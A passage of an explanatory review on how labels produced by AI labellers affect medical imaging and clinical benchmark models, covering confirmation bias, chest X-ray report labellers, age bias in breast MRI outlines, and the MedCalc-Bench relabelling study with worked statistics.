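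Researchers have also used AlphaFold's confidence scores, called pLDDT, as labels. *AlphaFold distillation for inverse protein design* trained a smaller network on up to 60 million of these scores, for use in designing protein sequences. If AlphaFold gives high scores to wrong predictions for some kind of protein, the smaller network learns to give that kind of protein high scores too.

### Confident errors and the filter

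In self-training, this problem is usually called *confirmation bias*. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) defines it as overfitting to wrong labels the network itself predicted. A confidence filter removes many wrong labels, but not those the network assigned with high confidence. *Towards Self-Adaptive Pseudo-Label Filtering for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2023) gives 95% as a typical threshold.

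Suppose a classifier looks for enlarged hearts on 10,000 unlabelled X-rays, 1,000 of them from intensive care. It is wrong on 900 of the other 9,000. In intensive care it labels all 500 normal hearts correctly but calls 450 of the 500 enlarged hearts normal, usually with high confidence. A 95% filter might then have this effect:

| | Labels | Wrong | Share wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All X-rays, before the filter | 10,000 | 1,350 | 13.5% |
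| All X-rays, after the filter | 6,800 | 460 | 6.8% |
| Enlarged hearts in intensive care, before | 500 | 450 | 90% |
| Enlarged hearts in intensive care, after | 410 | 400 | 98% |

The filter halves the overall error rate but makes the labels less accurate for the patients the classifier already gets wrong. Only 10 of the 410 remaining labels for these hearts, or 2.4%, are "enlarged", so a network trained on them will classify such hearts as normal with 97.6% confidence. In the next round, all 500 would pass the filter with the wrong label.

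Correct labels from outside can break the loop. In this example, outweighing the 400 wrong labels would take more than 390 expert-labelled enlarged hearts from intensive care, or 40 if each counted ten times. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* recommends the second approach, with a minimum number of truly labelled examples in every training batch. AlphaFold 2's fixed 25% share of experimental structures works in the same way. But weighting doesn't help if the expert labels include none of the kinds of cases the network gets wrong.

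Newer methods adjust the threshold instead. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists FlexMatch, which sets a separate threshold for each class, and FreeMatch, which adapts the threshold to the state of the network. In the example, a lower threshold for "enlarged" would let through all 50 correct labels, but these would be only 50 of 450, or 11%, and the new network would still learn to call these hearts normal.

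The danger grows when true labels are scarce. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) trained FlexMatch with fewer and fewer true labels and measured the share of the network's own labels that were correct at the end of training. That share dropped abruptly once the number of true labels fell below a certain level.

### What medicine usually lacks

Medical teams can copy parts of the AlphaFold procedure. They can filter a labeller's output by confidence, keep expert labels in the training mix and give those labels extra weight. But expert labels are much scarcer than experimental protein structures. Structure predictors have well over 100,000 of these structures to learn from, more than a hundred times the size of many expert-labelled chest X-ray collections.

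A shortage of correct labels also makes calibration hard to check. A confidence score can be right on average but badly wrong for intensive care patients, as in the example above, and finding that error requires correct labels for those patients. Jumper and colleagues checked theirs on 10,795 newly solved protein chains. The GPT-4o labeller for chest X-rays was tested on 210 reports, too few to measure its reliability separately for many kinds of patient.

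Protein researchers can check a predicted structure without labels, because atoms can't overlap and bonds have known lengths. The last stage of AlphaFold 2's training penalised structures that broke such rules. Medical imaging has only loose equivalents, such as the rule that a liver tumour must lie in the liver, and no rule of anatomy excludes the answer "normal heart". This may be the least important of the differences, because physical rules exclude impossible structures but not plausible wrong ones. When Jumper and colleagues corrected the remaining violations in finished predictions, accuracy did not improve. AlphaFold 3 dropped most of the penalties and was more accurate than AlphaFold 2, although EMBL-EBI notes that its predictions sometimes contain overlapping atoms.

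The most important thing that medicine often lacks is an independent measurement to test a model against. The organisers of CASP14 tested AlphaFold 2 against newly solved, unpublished structures, so any error it had learned from its own labels would have lowered its score. Some diagnoses have a comparable check, such as a biopsy or a later CT scan. For many others, the only reference standard is a radiologist's report or a second reader's opinion, which may contain the same errors as the training labels.

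## Labels for medical images

In 2017 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) released ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Its labels came from a program that searched the radiologists' reports for keywords. *CheXpert* (2019) describes a larger collection from Stanford Hospital, with 224,316 X-rays from 65,240 patients. A more elaborate program extracted its labels from the reports and later labelled the MIMIC-CXR collection.

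Many of the ChestX-ray14 labels did not match the images. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, the radiologist Oakden-Rayner (2019) checked 50 images for each label to judge whether the finding was there, using two rules. The permissive rule accepted anything that could plausibly be the finding, and the stricter rule was closer to clinical practice. The table compares the share of correct labels under each rule with the share that the collection's makers had reported for their program.

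| Label | Makers' figure | Permissive rule | Clinical rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enlarged heart | 100% | 70% | 52% |
| Fluid around the lung | 93% | 74% | 70% |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Pneumonia | 66% | 60% | 50% |
| Emphysema | not reported | 14% | 10% |
| Normal | 87% | 76% | 62% |

The program's makers had tested it on a different collection, so the columns are not strictly comparable. But some of the errors clearly arose because the program did not distinguish emphysema, a lung disease, from "subcutaneous emphysema", which is air trapped under the skin. Of the images labelled "emphysema", 86% showed air under the skin. A network trained on that label would mostly learn to detect air under the skin instead of the lung disease.

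The pneumothorax labels look much better, but 80% of the true cases already had a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. Among images without a drain, only 60% of the labels were correct. A classifier could therefore score well by recognising drains but fail on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

Oakden-Rayner blames most of the mismatch on the reports, which often leave findings out. The audit had one reader, who checked only the labels the program assigned, so it did not measure how many findings the program missed.

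Radiologists' own labels can have similar gaps. Oakden-Rayner also checked MURA, a collection of 40,561 arm and hand X-rays that radiologists had marked "normal" or "abnormal" while writing their reports. The radiologists had marked 92% of the images with fractures as abnormal, but only 60% of those with worn joints.

### How a program reads a report

A rule-based labeller first searches the report for phrases on a list, such as "enlarged heart". It then looks for nearby words that negate the finding ("no", "without") or hedge it ("possible", "cannot exclude"). Finally, it records the finding as present, absent or uncertain, or leaves it blank if the report does not mention it. *Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies* describes how the second step developed. An early method, NegEx, matches simple text patterns. NegBio, which labelled ChestX-ray14, also uses the sentence's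 grammar, and the CheXpert labeller refines NegBio's rules.

These rules can still fail on ordinary sentences. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a report that concludes "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia". The CheXpert labeller recorded pneumonia, apparently because it applied "no" only to the consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus).

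For the same study, two radiologists each checked 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, 20 for each of six labels. They agreed with only 49% to 59% of the labels. In CheXpert, at least one of them rejected the label on 70 images, and in 64 of these the written report supported the radiologist. Most of these errors therefore arose when the program extracted labels from the report, whereas Oakden-Rayner had mainly blamed the reports.

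The 49% to 59% range is not an error rate for the whole collections, because the sample contained equal numbers of common and rare labels. The radiologists also disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the images. Agreement was especially low for "lung cancer" (15% to 40%), but some of that disagreement may come from renaming the label, since the CheXpert labeller's nearest category is "lung lesion".

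*BRAX, Brazilian labeled chest x-ray dataset* (Reis, de Paiva and colleagues, 2022) gives error rates for each finding. The team adapted the CheXpert labeller to Portuguese and ran it on 24,959 examinations from a São Paulo hospital. They machine-translated the list of negating and hedging words, which three radiologists revised. Two radiologists then checked the labeller's output on 1,000 reports. In the table, "found" is the share of true mentions that the labeller detected, and "correct" is the share of its detections that were right.

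| Finding | Mentions found | Mentions correct | Hedges found | Hedges correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumothorax | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Enlarged heart | 98.6% | 91.0% | 97.5% | 84.8% |
| Pneumonia | 66.7% | 88.9% | 88.9% | 72.7% |
| Fluid around the lung | 97.7% | 87.8% | 20.0% | 66.7% |
| Lung opacity (a whitish area) | 88.5% | 98.6% | 66.7% | 11.8% |
| Fracture | 73.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

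The program missed a third of the pneumonia mentions but none of the pneumothorax mentions, probably in part because radiologists usually call a pneumothorax by its name but can suggest pneumonia in many ways. But the perfect score is probably based on only about ten of the 1,000 reports, since the program marked pneumothorax as present or absent in only 1% of the images in the whole collection.

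The scores for hedged findings vary even more, and most rest on small numbers. The scores for fluid around the lung, for example, would fit a program that found two of ten hedged findings. Enlarged hearts are an exception, since their scores suggest at least 40 hedged reports in the sample. But none of the 40,967 images in the published collection has an "uncertain" label for an enlarged heart. These hedges apparently became definite answers or blanks between the check and the release.

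Anyone training a classifier on labels that include "uncertain" has to make a similar choice. *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development* trained one set of classifiers on X-rays of the collarbone, elbow and thumb with every "uncertain" label changed to "true", and another set with every one changed to "false", then tested both sets on labels that people had corrected.

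### What language models have changed

Language models can label reports without a list of every possible phrase. CheXbert, an early one released in 2020, learned from 1,687 reports that people had labelled. Newer labellers use general-purpose language models that follow written instructions.

The most direct comparison of classifiers trained on old and new labels is in *Enhancing chest X-ray datasets with privacy-preserving large language models* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Mukherjee and Summers, 2024). The paper's labeller, MAPLEZ, uses a language model that hospitals can run on their own computers. It prompts the model about one finding at a time and separates "stable", which only compares a finding with an earlier scan, from "uncertain", whereas the CheXpert labeller combines the two.

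On 100-point scales, MAPLEZ's labels scored 3.6 points higher on F1 than those of the best competing labeller, and image classifiers trained on its output gained 1.1 points of AUC. Better labels alone gave a significant improvement, but the 1.1 points also reflect extra information that MAPLEZ extracts, such as where a finding is and how likely the radiologist thought it was. Language models do not always label reports better than CheXbert. Of the language-model instructions that Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues tested, only their own did better.

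Newer language models are much stronger, but comparing them with one another does not show how accurate their labels are. *Med-AR* (2026) measured how well seven models agreed on chest X-ray reports. The researchers chose Gemini 3 Flash to label MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert because it picked up more findings than the others. They had no expert labels to compare with, and they warn that errors shared by all seven models could go unnoticed. For chest CT, *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (Yamagishi, 2026) found that GPT-5.4 agreed with 96.4% of a public collection's existing labels.

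Even a model that read radiology reports perfectly would produce labels that differ greatly from what radiologists see on the images. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026), Fytas, Selby and colleagues had two radiologists label 650 chest X-rays from Cambridge without seeing the reports, and label the reports without seeing the images. A senior radiologist settled disagreements about the images. Across 12 kinds of finding, 59% of the findings on the images counted as absent in the reports, and 40% of the findings in the reports counted as absent on the images.

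The two radiologists rarely disagreed about a report's findings. Fytas and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For the four most common findings, kappa was 0.80 to 0.94 for the reports but only 0.15 to 0.67 for the images. For consolidation, the two readings of the reports agreed almost perfectly (0.94) but hardly matched the image labels (0.22).

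A better language model can fix misread negations, but it cannot close this gap. The image labels may be wrong too, because the radiologists who made them did not know the patients' histories, which doctors often use to decide whether a white area is an infection or fluid from a failing heart.

### Tumour outlines and age

None of these chest X-ray studies shows whether a labeller's bias against one group of patients grows in a model trained on its labels. A breast MRI study tested this by training the same kind of network on expert outlines of tumours and on machine-made ones.

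The scans came from MAMA-MIA, a public collection covering 1,506 patients in the United States, all scanned before chemotherapy. In *A large-scale multicenter breast cancer DCE-MRI benchmark dataset with expert segmentations*, Garrucho, Kushibar and colleagues (2024) trained nnU-Net, a widely used outlining network, on 331 tumours and ran it on the whole collection. Experts had already outlined 411 of the tumours. For the other 1,095, 16 experts corrected the network's drafts. Every patient therefore has an automated outline and an expert one.

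The usual measure of how well two outlines match is the *Dice score*, which the *Merlin Plus* project also used for its two radiologists. Here it runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). If two outlines each enclose 10 cubic centimetres and share 7, the score is (2 × 7)/(10 + 10), or 0.7.

Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Who Does Your Algorithm Fail?*, first compared the automated outlines with the expert ones. The average Dice score was 0.808 for patients up to about 40, 0.820 for those between 40 and 55, and 0.861 for older patients. Age explained only about 1% of the variation between patients, so many young patients had better outlines than many older ones.

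Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) then trained new networks on 349 patients from each age group, so that no group was overrepresented. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* reports the following average Dice scores. "Gap" is the older group's score minus the young group's.

| Outlines used for training | Outlines used for testing | Young | Middle | Older | Gap |
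| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert | Expert | 0.730 | 0.733 | 0.770 | 0.040 |
| Expert | Automated | 0.694 | 0.710 | 0.750 | 0.056 |
| Expert, some replaced for young patients | Expert | 0.732 | 0.738 | 0.774 | 0.042 |
| Expert, some replaced for older patients | Expert | 0.730 | 0.732 | 0.787 | 0.057 |
| Expert, equal numbers of hard cases | Expert | 0.732 | 0.731 | 0.768 | 0.036 |
| Automated | Expert | 0.680 | 0.713 | 0.746 | 0.066 |

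With expert outlines throughout, the network did slightly worse on young patients. Training on automated outlines lowered the score in every group, but the young group lost 0.051, about twice as much as either of the others. The gap grew from 0.040 to 0.066, an increase of 66%. The young group's average score fell by 7%, though some accounts of the study misreport the 66% as the fall in performance.

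For the second row, the researchers tested the same expert-trained network against the automated outlines instead, and its age gap looked 40% larger (0.056 instead of 0.040). Parikh and colleagues call this the "biased ruler" effect. They warn that flawed test outlines could hide unfairness, although in their own experiment the outlines exaggerated it.

The researchers also examined why young patients had lower scores. Giving each age group 143 easy and 206 hard cases left the gap almost unchanged, so young patients do not seem to score lower because they have more hard cases. Tumour size does not explain the gap either. The young patients' tumours were 66% larger on average, and larger tumours usually get higher Dice scores because an edge error of the same size affects a smaller share of the tumour. Parikh and colleagues conclude that young patients' tumours are harder to learn for reasons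 that case counts do not capture.

### How far the result can be trusted

The result in the last row fits the theory of systematic errors. The automated outlines were worse for young patients, and a network trained on them got worse mainly for young patients. The experiment is also one of the few to train the same network on both kinds of label, which separates the harm done by the labels from the difficulty of the task.

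However, Parikh and colleagues did not test whether the gap between age groups changed by more than chance would produce. They tested each network separately and found a significant gap with both expert training (p = 0.026) and automated training (p = 0.0006), but the smaller second p-value does not show that the two gaps differ. Based on the published spread of scores, the gap's increase of 0.026 would be only slightly larger than its standard error (about 0.023) if the two networks had been scored on different patients. They were scored on the same patients, which should make the comparison more precise, but how much more depends on individual patients' scores.

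The experiment with replaced outlines gives another reason for caution. The researchers replaced expert outlines with automated ones in one age group at a time, found "no meaningful effect", and concluded that the age gap did not depend on a small set of high-quality labels. But they replaced only outlines that two radiologists had rated good and that already closely matched the expert versions. Most of the expert versions were corrected drafts, and good drafts had needed very little correction. Because the replacements were nearly identical to the original labels, the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of bad labels.

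The gap also rose when the researchers replaced outlines for older patients, from 0.040 to 0.057. That increase is about two-thirds of the 0.026 increase in the main experiment. Small differences between outlines may matter more than the researchers thought. If they don't, then retraining the network can shift the gap by 0.017 on its own, which makes the increase of 0.026 less impressive. Training each network several times with different random starting points would help show which explanation is right, but the study used a single fixed starting point.

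The result counts as amplification when compared with the same network trained on expert outlines. Compared with the labeller, the amplification is smaller, as the gap grew by about 25%, from 0.053 to 0.066. This second comparison is rough because the labeller's gap covers all the patients, not only the balanced groups, and because the labeller had several advantages. It worked inside a box that marked the tumour's position, it had trained on 251 of the same patients, and experts had made most of the reference outlines by correcting its drafts.

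Some of these advantages may have hidden part of the harm. If an expert left a mistake in a draft, the automated and expert outlines share it, and a network that learned the mistake would not score lower for it. The automated outlines were probably better than they would be for new patients, because the labeller had already been given expert outlines for a sixth of the collection.

The study reports averages for each age group, so it does not show that the new network made mistakes on the same tumours as the labeller, which would be direct evidence that it inherited the labeller's errors. The study also covers only one collection, one labeller and one kind of network.

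### The MAMA-MIA challenge

There was less sign of a problem with age in a later competition that used the same collection for training. In *The MAMA-MIA Challenge*, Garrucho, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested tumour-outlining entries from 20 teams on patients from hospitals in Spain, Poland and Lithuania. They found no systematic difference in the results by age, menopausal status or breast density.

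Half of each team's score came from fairness. For each of these three characteristics, the organisers took the difference between the best and worst groups' average results, using both the Dice score and a measure of how far apart the outlines were. They averaged these differences and subtracted the result from 1. The five best teams scored about 0.95 on fairness, so their average gap was about 0.05, similar to the 0.040 that Parikh and colleagues found with expert training. Some of this gap is probably due to chance, because the age comparison alone used the best and worst of five groups. In the challenge, though, young patients did not consistently have the worst results.

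The challenge could easily have missed a modest disadvantage for young patients. Only 50 of its 574 European patients were under 40, and the average Dice score for a group that small has a standard error of about 0.03. Its results also do not contradict the finding about automated outlines, because the organisers gave every team the expert outlines to train on.

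## When the test answers are also machine-made

A test scores a model by comparing its answers with a reference standard. If an AI labeller supplied that standard, the labeller's errors cause some of the model's correct answers to be marked wrong and some of its mistakes to be marked correct. In the breast MRI study, for example, automated test outlines made the same network's age gap look 40% larger. A flawed standard usually makes a model look better than it is if the model and the labeller make the same mistakes, and worse if they make different ones.

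Researchers still test the newest models this way. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs* (2026) scored GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against labels derived from radiology reports. GPT-5.4 was best at ranking patients but had very low sensitivity, while Gemini caught most positive cases but raised many false alarms. Some of those misses and false alarms may have been errors in the labels.

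### Independent errors make a good model look bad

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients are ill. A labeller marks all of them as diseased but also marks 10% of the 9,000 healthy patients as diseased, which gives 1,900 "diseased" labels, 900 of them wrong. A perfect model flags only the 1,000 ill patients, so the 900 wrong labels are counted as misses and its measured sensitivity is 1,000/1,900, or 53%. If the labeller's specificity is 95% instead of 90%, there are 450 wrong labels and the perfect model's measured sensitivity is 1,000/1,450, or 69%.

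The general formula uses the same symbols as the one for noisy training labels: p is the prevalence, a the labeller's false-positive rate and b its false-negative rate. Let s be the model's true sensitivity and t its true specificity. Suppose also that the errors are *independent*: among patients with the same true condition, the model is no more likely to be wrong where the labeller is wrong. Then

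measured sensitivity = [s(1 − b)p + (1 − t)a(1 − p)] / [(1 − b)p + a(1 − p)].

The denominator is the share of patients the labeller marks "diseased". The numerator is the share that both the labeller and the model flag, made up of ill patients (first term) and healthy ones (second term). If v is the share of "diseased" labels that are correct, the formula shortens to

measured sensitivity = vs + (1 − v)(1 − t).

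A perfect model has s = t = 1, so its measured sensitivity is v. In the example with 900 wrong labels, a model with a true sensitivity and specificity of 90% would have a measured sensitivity of 52%, almost the same as the perfect model's 53%. Its measured specificity would still be lower, at 90% compared with the perfect model's 100%, because this labeller's "no disease" labels are all correct.

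The matching formula for measured specificity is wt + (1 − w)(1 − s), where w is the share of "no disease" labels that are correct. The table shows how a perfect model would score at different prevalences. In the two sensitivity columns, the labeller misses no cases, and in the last column, it produces no false positives.

| Prevalence | Measured sensitivity if the labeller flags 5% of healthy patients | Measured sensitivity if it flags 10% of them | Measured specificity if it misses 10% of ill patients |
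| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 17% | 9% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 69% | 53% | 99% |
| 50% | 95% | 91% | 91% |
| 90% | 99% | 99% | 53% |

The labeller's false alarms distort the test results most when the disease is rare, and its misses do when the disease is very common. If the model's errors are independent of the labeller's, the measured sensitivity can't exceed the true one unless the model flags healthy patients more often than ill ones. A larger test set makes the result more precise but doesn't remove the distortion. With 10,000 patients, chance moves the perfect model's 53% by only about a point.

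Independent errors can do more harm in a test than in training, because correct labels on similar training cases can outweigh a wrong one, while each wrong test label affects the score directly. *Label Accuracy in Electronic Health Records and Its Impact on Machine Learning* (2025) found this pattern with real errors, although they came from hospital records and not from an AI labeller. The study compared recorded diagnoses of gestational diabetes, a form of diabetes that begins in pregnancy, with validated ones. The records missed 564 of the 3,952 true cases, and 771 of the 4,159 recorded cases did not match the validated data. Correcting the training labels made almost no difference to a simple prediction model, but correcting the test labels improved its measured performance.

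That improvement was in average precision, which summarises how many of the patients a model ranks highest are positive. When the researchers added more false positives to the test labels, the AUC fell sharply, but average precision rose. This can happen because the average precision of a random guess equals the share of cases labelled positive, which increases when more healthy patients are marked as ill.

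### Copied errors make a bad model look good

Errors are unlikely to be independent when the same labeller supplies both the training and test labels, as GPT-4o did for the chest X-ray networks trained by Zhang and colleagues. If a model learns to reproduce the labeller in the example exactly, it flags the 1,000 ill patients and the same 900 healthy ones, and so agrees with every test label.

| | Perfect model | Model that copies half the errors | Model that copies all the errors |
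| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ill patients flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 0 | 450 | 900 |
| Measured sensitivity | 53% | 76% | 100% |
| Measured specificity | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Positive calls that are false | 0% | 31% | 47% |

The worst of the three models gets a perfect score, although nearly half of its positive predictions are false. The test reverses the models' true ranking, so a developer who chose the top scorer would get the model with the most false alarms.

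With independent errors, the model flags the labeller's false positives at the same rate as other healthy patients, 1 − t. With copied errors, it flags a larger share of those false positives, k, which replaces 1 − t in the formula. Measured sensitivity is then vs + (1 − v)k if the labeller misses nobody with the disease. k can't be calculated from the test results alone, because that requires knowing which labels are wrong.

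Copied misses are just as hard to see. In the earlier example with 1,000 enlarged hearts, labeller B missed 20 of 800 on the wards and 180 of 200 in intensive care, and the classifier trained on its labels found all the ward cases and none of the others. The classifier's true sensitivity is 80%, but measured against labeller B's own labels it would be 97.5% (780 of 800). Splitting the results by type of ward would help a little, since the classifier would score 0 of 20 in intensive care. But a developer could easily dismiss 20 cases as too few to matter, when intensive care really had 200.

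*Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (2026), a review of AI for finding inflammation around the tips of tooth roots, starts from a published score and works out the sensitivity it would imply for the disease itself. Suppose a model has a reported sensitivity and specificity of 90% against dentists' readings of flat X-rays, and the dentists catch 60% of true cases. The model flags 90% of the true cases the dentists caught. If it flags the ones they missed at its false-positive rate of 10%, its real sensitivity is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 58%. The review presents this as a hypothetical scenario, not a corrected score. The real sensitivity would be higher or lower than 58% if the model flagged more or less than 10% of the cases the dentists missed, and scores against the dentists' labels can't show which is the case.

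*Systematic* training errors can go unnoticed in the same way. *Impact of Noisy Labels on Dental Deep Learning* (2023) took correct boxes around calculus (hardened plaque) on dental X-rays and multiplied their areas by a fixed factor, making them consistently too small or too large. The study concludes that testing on noisy data may disguise the effects of noisy training data. For example, if a box with five times the correct area is drawn around the correct box, the correct box fills only a fifth of it. But the oversized box perfectly matches a test box enlarged by the same amount.

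The effect can also hide unequal performance across patient groups. *TRIAGE* (2026), a review of how to evaluate clinical AI, warns that a model may seem accurate for a group of patients because it reproduces historical bias in their diagnoses. It recommends documenting how people produced the reference labels and rescoring the model under different assumptions about those labels.

### A medical benchmark with labels from GPT-4

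The fullest account of both problems in one data set concerns *MedCalc-Bench* (2024), a test of medical arithmetic in which a model must calculate a score or value from a patient note. One such score, LACE, helps doctors predict readmission after a hospital stay. For example, a patient might get 4 points for a four-day stay, 3 for arriving as an emergency, 2 for other illnesses and 2 for two recent emergency visits, for a total of 11. The original release has 10,053 training questions and 1,047 test questions, covering 55 medical calculators. A numerical answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the label.

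The notes are real cases from medical journals, but language models did much of the labelling. GPT-3.5 matched notes to calculators, GPT-4 extracted the clinical values, and the benchmark's makers wrote scripts to combine those values into a score. The makers then reviewed the test questions by hand. They concluded that no model they tested was good enough for clinical use, because the models extracted wrong values, applied wrong rules and made arithmetic mistakes.

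*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2026) found some of the same kinds of mistakes in the labels. One question asks for the *anion gap*, a measure of acid in the blood, corrected for the protein albumin. The patient's uncorrected gap is 136 − 101 − 5 = 30, and the usual correction adds 2.5 × (4 − albumin). The note gives no albumin value, so the right response is that it doesn't contain enough information. GPT-4 apparently mistook the patient's haemoglobin, 17.1, for albumin. That is a physiologically impossible albumin level, and it produces a label of −2.75.

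Other errors came from the scripts or from pairing notes with the wrong questions. The script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates consciousness, counted one item twice. One question required a sodium correction meant for patients with high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low.

### The three-phase review

Doctors' time was the scarcest resource, so Ye and colleagues used a language model to find the labels most worth checking.

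1. **Checking the old labels.** Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, read each test question together with its label and the way GPT-4 and the script had arrived at it. Five copies worked separately. At least four of the five rejected the label on 279 of the 1,047 questions (26.6%), spread over 40 of the 55 calculators. A doctor who examined seven of these rejections agreed with all seven.
2. **Making new labels.** Gemini 2.5 Pro answered each question again from the note alone, with web search and a tool for running code. It could reply that the question had no answer. The researchers kept a new label if at least four of five runs agreed, or if three agreed and a fourth came close. This gave 887 new labels. Of these, 220 differed from the original by more than 5%, and another 66 declared the question unanswerable.
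3. **Asking doctors.** Three physicians worked out the answers to 50 questions on which the old and new labels disagreed strongly, in most cases without seeing either label. Each question went to one physician.

The 220 and the 66 together make 286 questions, or 27.3% of the test. Ye and colleagues call this a minimum, because 160 harder questions got no new label and their old labels may be wrong too. That is true only if the new label is right whenever the two disagree. In the physicians' sample, the original label was acceptable in 10 of 50 cases. At that rate, about 229 of the 286 original labels would be wrong, or 22% of the test, not counting any errors among the other questions.

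The two Gemini phases gave nearly the same figure, 26.6% and 27.3%, but their agreement is weak confirmation. If Gemini misapplies a scoring rule, all five copies are likely to make the same mistake in both phases, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge.

The physicians agreed with the new label on 37 of the 50 questions (74%) and with the original on 10 (20%), so when the two labels disagree, the new one is much more likely to be right. These 50 questions came from the cases where the labels disagreed most, so the error rates of 80% for the original labels and 26% for the new ones don't apply overall. A random sample would contain many more questions on which both labels match the physician.

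Some questions have no single right answer. Many notes follow a patient for weeks or months without making clear which day the score is for. Answers can also change with medical rules. Under older US guidance, clinicians multiplied high doses of methadone by 12 to get the morphine equivalent, but under the current version they multiply by 4.7. A dose of 80 milligrams a day therefore converts to 960 milligrams of morphine under the older guidance and 376 under the current one.

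### How much the old labels understated new models

Ye and colleagues tested four leading models from early 2026 on the 887 questions with new labels. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original labels, and the same answers scored 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the new ones.

These models had little room to score better against the original labels, which differed from the new labels on 286 of the 887 questions. A model that gave the new label every time would have scored only about 68% against the originals. One of the four scored 69.4%, so it must have matched some original labels that the review had rejected, either because those labels were right or because the model made the same mistakes as GPT-4.

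Independent errors have a simpler effect on numerical answers than on yes-or-no labels. A number can be wrong in so many ways that two unrelated mistakes seldom match, so a perfect model's score will roughly equal the share of labels that are correct. Chance matches are more common on scales with only a few possible values.

The 16 to 23 points may overstate the correction, however, because the new labels are also mostly machine-made. The four models had the same kinds of tools as the Gemini labeller, web search and code, and may have found the same web pages and misread the same rules. Any shared mistake counts as a correct answer under the new labels. This is a real concern given the earlier finding that more accurate language models share more of their errors. The physicians' 50 answers don't have this problem, but they cover too few questions, and too unusual a selection, to measure it.

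### Training on the old and the new labels

Developers also use benchmark labels to train models. To test how the wrong labels affect training, Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 4,593 questions that Gemini had relabelled. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries out answers and a training program makes the rewarded ones more likely. Each copy wrote eight answers to each question, and the program made those with a higher reward than the average of the eight more likely. One copy was rewarded for matching the original labels and the other for matching Gemini's. Everything else was the same, including the order of the questions.

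| Test | Trained on original labels | Trained on new labels | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 questions answered by physicians | 38.4% | 51.9% | 13.5 points |
| 887 questions, scored against the new labels | 62.6% | 71.4% | 8.7 points |

The model answered 28% of the physicians' questions correctly before training, so training on even the original labels improved it. But training on the new labels improved it much more, and since only the labels differed, this is good evidence that wrong labels caused the lower score. The direction of the difference on the 887 questions was also the same across nine combinations of training settings.

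The size of the gain is less certain. On 50 questions, 13.5 points is about seven more correct answers. The published 95% interval, 10.6 to 16.6 points, is too narrow to account for so few questions and seems to reflect only how much the scores varied late in training. The 50 questions also came from the cases where the labels disagreed most, which is where the choice of training labels should matter most.

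The 887-question test is larger, but Gemini labelled the training questions and most of the test answers. A model trained on Gemini's labels could learn Gemini's mistakes and gain points for repeating them. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model trained on new labels also did better when scored against the physicians' answers.

Part of the gain probably came from learning when not to answer. The original labels always contained an answer, so the copy trained on them was never rewarded for replying "unknown". In the new labels, 5.7% of the training questions and 7.4% of the test questions have no answer. A model that always gave a number would lose 7.4 points on the 887 test questions, which could account for much of the 8.7-point gap. The original labels would still have caused this harm, which is worrying in medicine because the model would have learned to invent scores that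 the patient's note can't support.

The gap is much smaller than the share of labels that disagreed, probably because of the training method. A label such as −2.75 is so strange that none of the model's eight attempts is likely to match it. All eight then get the same reward for their answers, and the model learns almost nothing from the question. A script that makes the same mistake for every patient is more dangerous, because the model can learn the faulty rule and earn rewards by following it.

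Ye and colleagues also tested the two copies on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, and on two later versions of the calculator benchmark. The copy trained on new labels scored higher in every comparison, but only by 0.2 to 1.9 points, with an average of about 0.9. Most of the benefit was therefore specific to the original benchmark's questions.

### What later versions changed

The benchmark's makers released versions 1.1 and 1.2 in November 2025. According to their release notes, they repaired the calculators and replaced some mismatched patient notes. Ye and colleagues estimate that version 1.2 replaced about 70% of the original test questions and annotations. In December the makers started another version, called "Verified", but did not specify how they had verified it.

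Scores from different versions of the benchmark aren't comparable, and not everyone switches to the newer version. Anthropic reported results on the benchmark when it launched Claude for Healthcare in January 2026. Ye and colleagues came much closer to reproducing these results with the original version than with version 1.2.

Errors have also survived the revisions. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, checked the code of all 55 calculators against medical sources and found more than 20 errors, several of which had reached the labels. Some were systematic errors of the kind a model can learn. In one widely used score, a misspelled name, "liver_diease", removed the points for liver disease from every patient who had it. Another mismatch left the points for chronic illness out of APACHE-II, which rates how ill intensive care patients are.

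Krohn-Grimberghe then tested models on the 1,100 questions of the Verified version. GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, scored 52% on its own and 82% when given the formula for each question. Much of the original difficulty therefore lay in remembering formulas. Even with the formulas, it failed 198 questions, of which GPT-5.2-Thinking, a stronger model, solved 140. Of the remaining 58, the audit attributed 19 to the labels or the scoring and 29 to the model, and left 10 undecided. The APACHE-II mismatch accounted for 10 of the 19.

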